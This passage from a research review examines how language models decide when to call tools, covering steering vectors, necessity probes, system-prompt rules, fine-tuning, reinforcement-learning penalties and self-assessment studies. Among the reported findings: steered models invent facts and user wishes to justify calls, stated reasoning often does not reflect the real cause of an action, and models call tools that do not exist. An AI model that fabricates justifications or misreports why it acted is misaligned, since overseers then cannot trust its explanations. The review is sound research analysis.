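*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* achieved similar control without measuring ability. The paper used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first and replied in text to the second. It then computed a vector from the average difference in activations between the two. Adding the vector on new "discuss" requests made the model always call the tool, and subtracting it on "write" requests made the model never call it. The vector also worked, though less reliably, in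 long telecom support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it suppressed 37% of calls and produced a call on 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%.

They also removed parts of the scaffold to find where the tendency to call comes from. Without the template that shows how to write a call, Qwen3-8B almost never made one. With only that template, it made a call almost every time, even for "discuss" requests. The tool descriptions made it respond to the wording of the request. With the full scaffold, the average probability of a call was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for "discuss" requests.

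This points to a simpler explanation of the mismatch, which is that the decision depends mainly on the scaffold and the kind of request the user seems to be making. The activations might contain information about the model's own limits that was never used in the decision. But the researchers chose pairs in which one verb settles the outcome, and they say other requests may work differently.

Evidence from factual questions suggests that information about need influences the decision to call a tool, but that the model still calls tools too rarely. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's activations on the questions that made it most likely to begin a tool call with those on the questions that made it least likely, and used the average difference as their steering direction. On questions about obscure people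 and places, Qwen3-4B answered 29% correctly and hardly ever searched. With steering, it made about 1.1 searches per question and answered 56% correctly.

The searches that steering added were also concentrated on obscure subjects, which the model was less likely to know. Without steering, the model's tendency to begin with a call was almost the same for famous and obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. If steering had only raised that tendency equally for all subjects, the new searches would have been spread evenly, so something else in the activations must have led the model to search more for obscure subjects once it was more willing to search.

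This counts against a strict knowing-doing gap, in which recognizing the need for a tool has no effect on whether the model calls one. The evidence is limited because page views are the same for every model and only roughly indicate what a particular model knows. The distinction still matters, because a poorly set threshold would be much easier to fix than a missing connection between recognition and action.

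Another experiment shows why angles between directions are a poor guide to what makes a model call a tool. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) used steering to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls on mathematics problems from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, and accuracy fell only from 51% to 48%. On questions that required current information, a smaller cut in calls lowered accuracy from 56% to 45%. Steering changed the model's behaviour even though the activations at tool calls were not closely aligned with the steering direction.

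All these experiments concern whether a model calls a tool. The choice of which tool to call seems to be partly separate. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports other directions that switch a call from one tool to another.

### Asking for a judgement first

If models recognise their needs but don't act on them, making the recognition explicit might help. Cheng and colleagues asked each model to say whether it needed a tool, "yes" or "no", and then to answer the original question. The table uses MCC to compare how well need is predicted by the model's ordinary calls (calculated from their counts) and by its yes-or-no answers. The "changed" columns give the share of questions on which asking first changed whether the model called the tool.

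| Model | Arithmetic: calls | Arithmetic: yes/no | Arithmetic: changed | TruthfulQA: calls | TruthfulQA: yes/no | TruthfulQA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 49% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 30% | 0.06 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 18% | 0.23 | undefined | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 29% | 0.10 | −0.04 | 27% |

The yes-or-no answers tracked need poorly. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question, which leaves the MCC undefined. But in three of the eight comparisons, the answers tracked need better than the tool calls the same models make when they aren't asked about need. One of the three was Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, where the ordinary calls were worse than chance.

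The models mostly acted on their stated judgements. On arithmetic, their calls contradicted their answers on 2% to 5% of problems for three models and 20% for the fourth. On TruthfulQA, the rate ranged from 0% to 36%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with an answer already in its context. In these cases, the main failure was that the model judged badly and then followed its judgement, which is the reverse of a knowing-doing gap. Cheng and colleagues object that real prompts rarely ask for a judgement first and that asking changes the behaviour, so the result may not describe ordinary use. That is reasonable, but it leaves the probe as the only evidence that the model had recognised its need in ordinary use.

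### Instructions and reasoning before the call

Sun and colleagues tried a less direct way of improving the decision on their When2Tool benchmark, by varying the instructions. The five versions required tools, set no requirement, allowed tools only if necessary, described them as expensive, or forbade them. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by an average of just 0.06 per task. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. For each call avoided, accuracy fell by about 11 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones, so the models skipped many calls they needed.

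In a second set of runs, called Reason-then-Act, the models first had to reason about whether they could do the task directly. This worked fairly well for Qwen3-14B, which made 28% fewer calls while its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.0%. Accuracy fell much further for the Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

With the reasoning step, Llama-3.1-8B made about two tool calls over the 2,250 tasks, down from 3,708 without it. It still made only about nine when the instruction made tools mandatory, and the larger model made none under any of the five instructions. Sun and colleagues report that the Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but did not produce a call in the required format. This collapse had little to do with self-assessment, since better awareness of its limits would not help a model that writes "I will use the calculator"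 and then doesn't call it.

The probes still predicted need well for these models, which Sun and colleagues treat as striking evidence that a model can know something it cannot express. But the Llama models did express an intention to use tools, and then failed to write a valid call. This suggests a failure of execution, and does not show that the probe had found a judgement missing from the text.

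Reasoning can also stop a model from using a tool that it would otherwise use well. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked through a calculation in its reasoning, reached a confident but wrong answer and never used its code tool. Without the reasoning step, the same model used the tool correctly. In another case, it reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and never searched for it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

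### A decision before the reasoning

Reasoning may also do little to improve a choice if the model has largely made it already. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. In both benchmarks they used, the available tools suit some requests but not others. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The probes' accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. Their predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

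The researchers then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. When the models reasoned first, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play music. When steered towards a tool call, it noted the same problem in its reasoning but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how the reasoning changed. On one benchmark, these judges agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those cases, they judged that the model had invented facts, default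 values or user wishes to justify the call.

Written reasoning can therefore justify a call that has another cause, so the reasons a model gives for using a tool may not be why it used it. It is less clear that models normally decide before they reason. On these benchmarks, the request and the list of tools largely determine the right action, so a probe could predict the outcome by detecting that a tool doesn't fit, even if the model decided later. The steering vector came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers kept applying it while the model wrote. The reversals therefore don't show that the early state was enough to determine the choice.

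The finding fits work on other tasks. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that probes could predict a model's final answer before it wrote out its reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. But Esakkiraja and colleagues labeled what the model did, not whether it needed the tool. An early decision to call a tool is evidence of self-knowledge only if it depends on the model's own limits.

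### Letting the probe decide

A developer can use the probe's prediction without settling these questions. Cheng and colleagues used the necessity probe to control tool calls, a method they call guided decoding. They forced the model to begin a tool call when the probe predicted a need and blocked it from beginning one otherwise. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions on which tool use disagreed with need. The last column gives the approximate percentage for a model that never calls a tool, based on the full set of questions.

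| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | No calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

The probe reduced mismatches by 35% to 77%. The largest reduction, for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, is the least impressive because switching off the calculator would have achieved most of it. The probe did much more for Llama-3.1-8B, which needed the calculator on about 41% of problems. These figures measure agreement with the ten-run labels, not how many more answers would be correct.

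Sun and colleagues used a gentler method, Probe&Prefill, in which the probe determines the first sentence of the model's reply. That sentence is a statement either that the model can answer directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Reading the probe takes less than a millisecond, and changing its threshold trades accuracy against the number of calls.

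With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average and lost an average of 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points and Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The gain is hard to attribute to the probe because the larger model mostly did not follow the sentence. Its accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.2% at nearly every threshold, so the probe's selection of tasks made little difference. When Sun and colleagues forced the form of the reply, that model followed the probe, and its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold fell to 56.0%.

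The method looks better on the Qwen models, where the sentence did change the decision. Sun and colleagues also tried it with Qwen3-4B on the six public sets of search questions. On HotpotQA, searches fell by 50% and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, but on Natural Questions, searches fell by only 6% and accuracy dropped from 44.8% to 42.0%. These results use the best threshold for each set, chosen after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

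The most useful comparison for self-knowledge keeps the same two sentences and changes only how they are selected. For Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues replaced the probe with three signals from the model's own output. These were a stated confidence from 0 to 100, the probability that the model would begin with a tool call, and "self-ask", the probability that it would answer "No" when asked if it could solve the task without tools. The table shows the accuracy for each at similar numbers of calls per task.

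| Signal | Calls per task | Accuracy | Calls per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.76 | 90.4% | 0.46 | 84.8% |
| Self-ask | 0.76 | 87.1% | 0.50 | 81.4% |
| Probability of a call | 0.76 | 85.6% | 0.45 | 78.4% |
| Stated confidence | – | – | 0.52 | 82.4% |

The model gave many tasks the same confidence score, so several thresholds produced the same result. This is why stated confidence has no entry for the larger number of calls.

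The probe did best, but unlike the other signals, it was trained on 900 tasks on which the researchers had already tested the model. Some of its advantage may therefore come from what it learned about the benchmark from those tests. Self-ask came within about three points of the probe without that training. It was also a better signal than the model's own tendency to begin with a tool call, so asking Qwen3-4B about its ability revealed information that its tool use did not fully reflect.

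This is consistent with the poor yes-or-no answers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. An overconfident model can answer "no tool" to nearly everything and still give that answer a lower probability on the tasks it would fail. An adjustable threshold on that probability can make use of the difference, which is lost if only the yes-or-no answer is recorded.

Wu and colleagues also trained estimators on models' activations. One predicted when a model needed a tool better than the model's own reports did, and using it to decide when to call a tool gave better results than the model's own decisions for most models and tools. A second estimator, which predicted whether a call would improve the answer, was less reliable. This limits any fix based on need alone, because a model may correctly detect that it can't answer a question and still lack good information about whether a search would help.

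## How training and instructions shape tool use

A developer who doesn't want to run a probe alongside a model can try to change the model's choices directly, through instructions or further training. How much the model can learn about itself depends on the kind of instruction or training. Instructions describe the task and, like examples labelled by an outsider, are the same for every model. Examples based on the model's own successes and failures, and rewards for its own correct answers, carry information about that particular model. Even then, the model may learn only a rule about tasks, such as using code for big numbers.

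### Limits written into the prompt

The quickest fix is to specify when the model should use a tool in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, and the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated that when a user asks for a count, Claude "explicitly counts the words, letters, or characters by assigning a number to each." This instruction calls for written counting rather than a program, but it works in the same way, because a model that follows it doesn't have to recognise that it is weak at counting.

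Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noticed that the line was gone from the Claude 4 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 still counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, both in the app and through the API, where these prompts don't apply. One famous word is weak evidence, but *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) describes such lines as temporary fixes that become unnecessary once developers train the next model to behave that way. If that happened here, the new model could do more without instructions, and the developer updated the rule to match.

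Rules about searching can override the model's own judgement. The published prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 tells it to search for current news without asking permission, and to take special care over events such as deaths and elections. Leaked instructions that Willison quotes require at least five tool calls if a user asks for a "deep dive". An unconfirmed leak, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), tells the model to search for present-day facts even when it is confident. This rule is sensible because prices and office-holders change after training, so a model can be confident of a fact that is no longer true.

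### Lessons from another model's labels

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models when they need a tool by training them on worked examples. Their dataset has over 3,000 questions, each of which combines something language models usually do well with something they usually do badly. Some mix simple arithmetic with hard mathematics, or stable facts with fast-changing ones. Others are vague requests that require asking the user for details, which counts as a tool call here. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool (guided by answers in the source data) and justified each choice. The researchers then fine-tuned five Llama and Mistral models on the results.

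The paper reports 24% fewer tool calls and 37% better performance. Both figures are averages over very different results, which can be recalculated from the paper's data. The table shows the average relative change across the five models. Tool calls are compared with those of the same models given tools but no extra training, and scores are compared with those of the best baseline.

| Task | Tool calls | Score |
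|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −65% | +7% |
| Stable and changing facts | −40% | +16% |
| Vague requests | +33% | +54% |

Most of the improvement came from vague requests, where the models used their tool more. The training therefore seems to have reduced overuse in mathematics and underuse in conversation. The effect also carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data. Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.53 calls per problem to 0.76 and still got 83% right. It had got 82% right without tools, so many of the remaining calls were probably unnecessary too.

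Qian and colleagues describe this as calibrating the models' self-awareness, but all five models learned from the same labels. Without tools, Mistral-7B solved 17% of the mathematics problems and Mistral-Small solved 72%. After training, Mistral-7B made 0.60 calls per problem, the fewest of the five, and Mistral-Small made 0.79. Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%. If each model had learned its own limits, the weakest should have made the most calls. This evidence is only suggestive, because averages don't show which problems the calls were for.

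### Lessons from the model's own results

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same 900 tasks, with the model-specific labels they had used for their probes. Each model was trained on its own direct answers to the tasks it had solved alone, and on transcripts of itself using tools for the tasks it had failed. The table shows the results on the 2,250 single test tasks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
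|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 91.0% | 2,709 | 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 91.3% | 2,118 | 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 81.7% | 3,708 | 3,777 |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only the smallest made clearly fewer tool calls. Training on more data didn't reduce calls for Qwen3-4B. With 6,000 examples, it reached 90.0% accuracy, and its calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights, left the number of calls almost unchanged.

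The labels contained useful information, since a probe trained on the original 900 reduced the same model's calls to 0.58 per task at 88.5% accuracy, but imitation didn't turn that information into fewer calls. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to predict every token of its own responses, and the decision to call a tool takes up only a few of them. Sun and colleagues say a better training objective might work, and cite Xu and others (2025), who roughly halved calls by training models to use tools only when their confidence was low.

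The total number of tool calls may also understate what the models learned. A model could stop calling tools on tasks it can do on its own and start calling them on tasks it can't, without changing the total. Higher accuracy with the same number of calls could result from this shift, or equally from better use of the tools.

### Rewarding answers and charging for calls

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for when a tool is necessary, because the reward depends on the model's own results. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each call loses 0.1. If a model solves a type of problem 95% of the time directly and 99% of the time with a calculator, direct answers average 0.95 points and calls average 0.89, so training favours answering directly. If it solves another type only 40% of the time directly but still 99% of the time with the calculator, direct answers average 0.40 and calls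 0.89, so training favours the calculator. This is the earlier cost rule applied with the model's own *p* and *q*, which nobody has to measure.

Without a penalty for tool calls, using the calculator scores higher in both cases. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, argue that training for correctness alone therefore leads to excessive calls. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised tool use on Countdown, a puzzle similar to Game 24, from under one call per attempt to about one. Accuracy also rose, so the extra calls may have been worth making.

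A model's tool use also depends partly on its earlier training, even when the current reward is the same. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. Models rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. Others were first rewarded for using tools, and they kept making three to five calls per question in a second stage that rewarded accuracy alone.

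*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a heavy penalty on tool calls early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *ASTRA* (2026) shows that training is also sensitive to what the reward measures. Rewarding only the number of sub-tasks completed made interactions grow longer until training collapsed, while rewarding only the precision of tool use quickly made them very short. Training was stable when the reward combined the two.

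A developer also has to decide how many calls are too many. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a budget *B*, based on the number of calls in a reference solution, and adds this term to the reward:

*R* = −*α* × max(0, *n* − *B*) / *B*

Here *n* is the number of calls and *α* sets the size of the penalty. With a budget of four calls, the penalty is *α*/2 for six calls and zero for four or fewer. The budget is the same however able the model is, so even reinforcement learning can teach a model a boundary for tool use that someone else set, rather than one based on its own abilities.

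For each training question, *LightSearcher* (2025) stores the smallest number of searches with which the model has reached a good answer, and it penalises only searches beyond that number. Once the model has answered a question correctly from memory, it is penalised for any search on that question. If it has never succeeded with fewer than three searches, it can make three without penalty. The weakness is that a single success sets the minimum, so after one lucky guess the model would be penalised for searching on a question that it usually gets wrong.

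OTC, a method by Wang and colleagues, compares several attempts at the same problem and takes the fewest tool calls in any correct attempt as its standard. The first version of their paper, *OTC*, reports up to 73.1% fewer calls with comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) disputes that accuracy stays comparable, citing a 14.2% drop as one example. Its method adjusts the penalty for calls to the difficulty of the problem. On AIME 24, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points with 44.4% fewer calls. The comparison between the two methods was uneven, though, because OTC's models could make three calls per problem and AdaTIR's only one. *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that OTC's standard shifts as the model changes. If every correct attempt uses two calls, two becomes the standard, even if one would have been enough.

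### Calls to tools that do not exist

Training that makes a model better at reasoning can make it worse at noticing that it has no suitable tool. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. One request was for the current time in Park Forest Village. The correct response was to say that no suitable tool was available. A language model judged whether the tested model had instead invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

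Qwen2.5-7B invented tools on 34.8% of requests when it had none. Reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with written reasoning before each action, raised the rate to 90.2%. The same training without written reasoning raised it to 41.4%. Training only on mathematics, without tools, also increased the rate.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step matters most. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more from its training. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28, so part of the difference may come from how thoroughly each one learned to use tools. The size of the effect also varies widely. Turning reasoning on in Qwen3-32B raised the rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%.

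This failure differs from overuse. Every request in the test required a tool, so a model that tried to call one had judged its need correctly. It was wrong about which tools were available, even though the prompt listed them. If training tasks always come with the right tool, a model never loses reward for assuming it has one.

### Training a model to report what it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses trivia to directly reward a model for judging itself accurately, which none of the methods above does. The model gets a *direct question*, such as which city David Soul comes from, and, in a separate conversation, a *meta question* about whether it knows the answer. Because the conversations are separate, the model can't simply endorse an answer it has just given.

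Counting how often the two agree would be misleading, since a model that gets 90% of the questions right could reach 90% agreement by always saying yes. Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology called type-2 *d′*:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model said it knew, and the false alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the model's yes or no carries no information about whether it answers correctly. Park and colleagues treat a *d′* of 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

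The hit and false alarm rates in this table are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

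GPT 5.2 reported knowing the answer to 77% of the questions it got wrong. If it searched only when it reported not knowing the answer, it would skip most of the searches it needed.

To train the small models, Park and colleagues made many copies of each, added random noise to every copy's weights, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A model that said "yes", claiming to know the answer, earned 2 points if it answered correctly and none if it didn't. Saying "no" earned 1 point either way. If only accurate self-reports had been rewarded, a model could have scored perfectly by answering every question wrongly and always saying "no".

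The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training. When Park and colleagues told the 3B model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know an answer, its choice to answer or abstain matched its knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

*d′* corrects for a tendency to say yes, but it doesn't show where the model's information comes from. A model could do well by saying "no" whenever a question looks obscure. To rule this out, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. Its accuracy on the set rose from 1% to 52%, but its self-reports hardly reflected the new knowledge, with a *d′* of 0.20. After self-report training on real trivia only, *d′* on the invented events rose to 0.65. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model consults its internal state.

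Their other figures make that hard to accept. After the training, the model got 51.09% of the invented questions right, and its self-reports matched its results 48.97% of the time. A model that always said "no" would have matched 48.91% of the time. For *d′* to also be 0.65, the model must have said "no" to all but roughly one question in a thousand, so the increase comes from a handful of answers. A model that had learned to deny knowing unfamiliar names would also say "no" to nearly every question about invented events, and the experiment was meant to exclude that shortcut.

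### Changing the ability and watching the tool use

Teaching a model a new skill and testing whether its tool use changes is still the right kind of experiment. While a model's ability stays the same, a learned rule and an estimate of its own reliability can produce identical tool calls. The calls should differ once the ability changes and the questions stay the same. After becoming reliable at six-digit products, a model that follows a rule like "big numbers, use code" will keep using the interpreter for them, while a model that estimates its own reliability should start answering directly. If researchers then damage the skill, or cap the written reasoning it depends on, the second model should go back to using the interpreter.

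A drop in tool calls after training doesn't show that a model knows when it needs the tool, because practice at answering directly also makes it a habit. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, without access to its zoom tool. Afterwards, calls brought almost no gains on problems that the model couldn't solve alone and did almost no harm on those it could, which suggests that it had largely stopped calling the tool on both. If it had been tracking its own ability, it would have stopped only on problems where it had improved. A small bonus for correct answers that used the tool instead raised calls on both kinds of problem.

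Invented facts would make a cleaner test. Researchers could teach a model the years of half of a set of fictional treaties, then give it a search tool and ask for the years of all of them. The wording of the questions would not reveal which years it had been taught. The model might still search less for treaties whose names it had seen before, so the researchers would also need to teach it something else about the other half, such as where each treaty was signed. If it then searched less for the years it had learned than for the others, its tool use would depend on what it knew.

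To test whether a model's tool use depends on self-knowledge or on learned rules, researchers would have to change the model's ability without rewarding or correcting its tool use. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for each call, tool use can follow ability even if the model has learned only rules, because training replaces each rule when it stops earning reward. Park and colleagues came closest to this test, but they measured what a model said about its knowledge, not when it called a tool. They suggest self-assessment in models that use tools as a topic for future work.

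## What models say and predict about their own abilities

Another way to find out whether a model knows its limits is to ask it. Park and colleagues did this with trivia, where the model only had to say whether it knew an answer. Coding is harder to judge because the model has to estimate whether a program it hasn't written yet will work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for such estimates.

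Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The model read each task and estimated its chance, from 0% to 100%, of solving it in one attempt. In the prompt, they warned the model that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately. They turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could otherwise work out the whole solution before giving its estimate.

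Such estimates can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches its actual success rate, so that it solves about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. *Discrimination*, measured by AUROC, is whether the model gives higher estimates to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. A model that solves half the tasks and always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't show which tasks need a tool. If a model instead answers 95% for every task it will solve and 90% for every task it will fail, it discriminates perfectly but is badly overconfident.

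Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently less overconfident or better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate successes from failures, tended to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

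Overconfidence can fall without self-knowledge improving. Barkan and colleagues measure overconfidence as the average prediction minus the actual success rate. If every model in a family predicted 80%, overconfidence would fall from 40 points to 20 as the success rate rose from 40% to 60%. The improvement in AUROC is better evidence of better self-knowledge, because a constant prediction would leave AUROC at 0.5.

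### Turning down work

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline. The model could solve half of the tasks. They kept earlier contracts and their outcomes in the context and instructed the model to learn from its failures.

If a model accepts a share *h* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *f* of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

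½(*h* − *f*).

A model earns nothing if it accepts every task or none, and 50 cents if it accepts exactly the solvable ones. If it accepts 96% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the others, it earns 8 cents. With the same ranking of tasks but a higher threshold for accepting them, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others, and earn 20 cents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it accepted only about half. Its profit rose, although it got no better at ranking the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Every model remained overconfident, with an average predicted success rate above 50% even after a run of contracts in which it could not do half the tasks.

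Each model decided fairly consistently, mostly accepting contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and declining those below it, with some aversion to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided more or less rationally given their estimates, and that the estimates were the problem. This is nearly the opposite of a knowing-doing gap. However, the reply format may explain some of the consistency. The models had to write the estimate and then the decision on a single line, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, as they did with yes-or-no judgements before a tool decision.

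The contracts also provide little evidence about what is specific to each model. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore choose well by recognising hard tasks, without any information about itself. The probes for tool necessity had the same problem.

### Confidence that rises during a task

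Once a model has started a task, it has more information for judging whether it will succeed, since it can read the code and run it. To test whether this helps, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in existing software. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

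For most models, the estimates did not improve as Barkan and colleagues had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so AUROC improved at first. Their confidence then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Asking for a final estimate after the work was submitted helped several of them, but only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail at the end than after their first call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

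An agent's confidence matters for tool use because a drop in confidence is a good reason to run another test. If its confidence keeps rising while its work goes wrong, the agent has less and less reason to check that work.

### Models that mistake themselves for older ones

The newest models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both about a year old. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), published on 5 December, reports quick tests in which the latest Claude and OpenAI models tended to underestimate themselves.

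Variengien first asked models, "Which AI model do you think you are?" The models had no system prompt and could give several guesses, with a probability for each. They identified the right family (such as Claude or ChatGPT), but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). In an ordinary chat app, the system prompt gives a model this information, so a correct answer there shows only that the model can read its prompt.

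Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap tier, whereas Fable 5.2 is one of the two models at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

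The models then got free access to the web and to code so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released after that date. This inference is sound, but anyone who knew the date could make it, and it uses no evidence about what the model can do.

Variengien suggests that a model's *self-model*, meaning what it represents about its own identity, abilities and limits, comes mostly from text about older systems. Most of the training text was written before the model existed, so it describes earlier chatbots and their scores. Reinforcement learning on huge numbers of hard tasks then changes the model's weights so that it succeeds more often, but seems to leave it with no information about how well it did. When someone asks about its abilities, the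 model bases its answer on the text about earlier systems.

The similar estimates from Fable and Haiku fit this explanation, since two models trained on much the same text would give similar answers even if their abilities differed. Another possible explanation is that developers train models to sound modest. A model could also have a fair idea of which tasks it can do and still give the wrong number, because a good estimate requires knowing the index's scale and how far the top scores have moved since the training data ended.

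Barkan and colleagues' finding of overconfidence is compatible with Variengien's finding of underestimation. Barkan and colleagues asked a model for its chance of success on one programming task, while Variengien asked for a general score on a scale that compares models. A model can overrate its chance on nearly every task it sees and still rank itself too low among other models. The models tested are also a year or more apart. If models' beliefs about their abilities lag behind their actual abilities, progress alone could turn overestimates into underestimates, because a rating that was too high for a model in 2025 may be too low for its successor.

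Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the model overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one model apparently underrates its general ability while overrating its particular ideas.

These errors would affect tool use in opposite ways. Much older text describes language models as bad at arithmetic, so a model with outdated beliefs about its abilities might use a calculator for six-digit products that it would reliably get right. A model that overrates its chance of solving a particular problem would tend to answer directly when it should use a tool. An average confidence score could hide both errors.

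### Predicting its own replies

A model could know its success rate and still be unable to predict what it will say. A language model cannot run itself inside a single reply to see how it would respond to another prompt. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested whether 15 models could predict their own word associations, refusals and difficulties.

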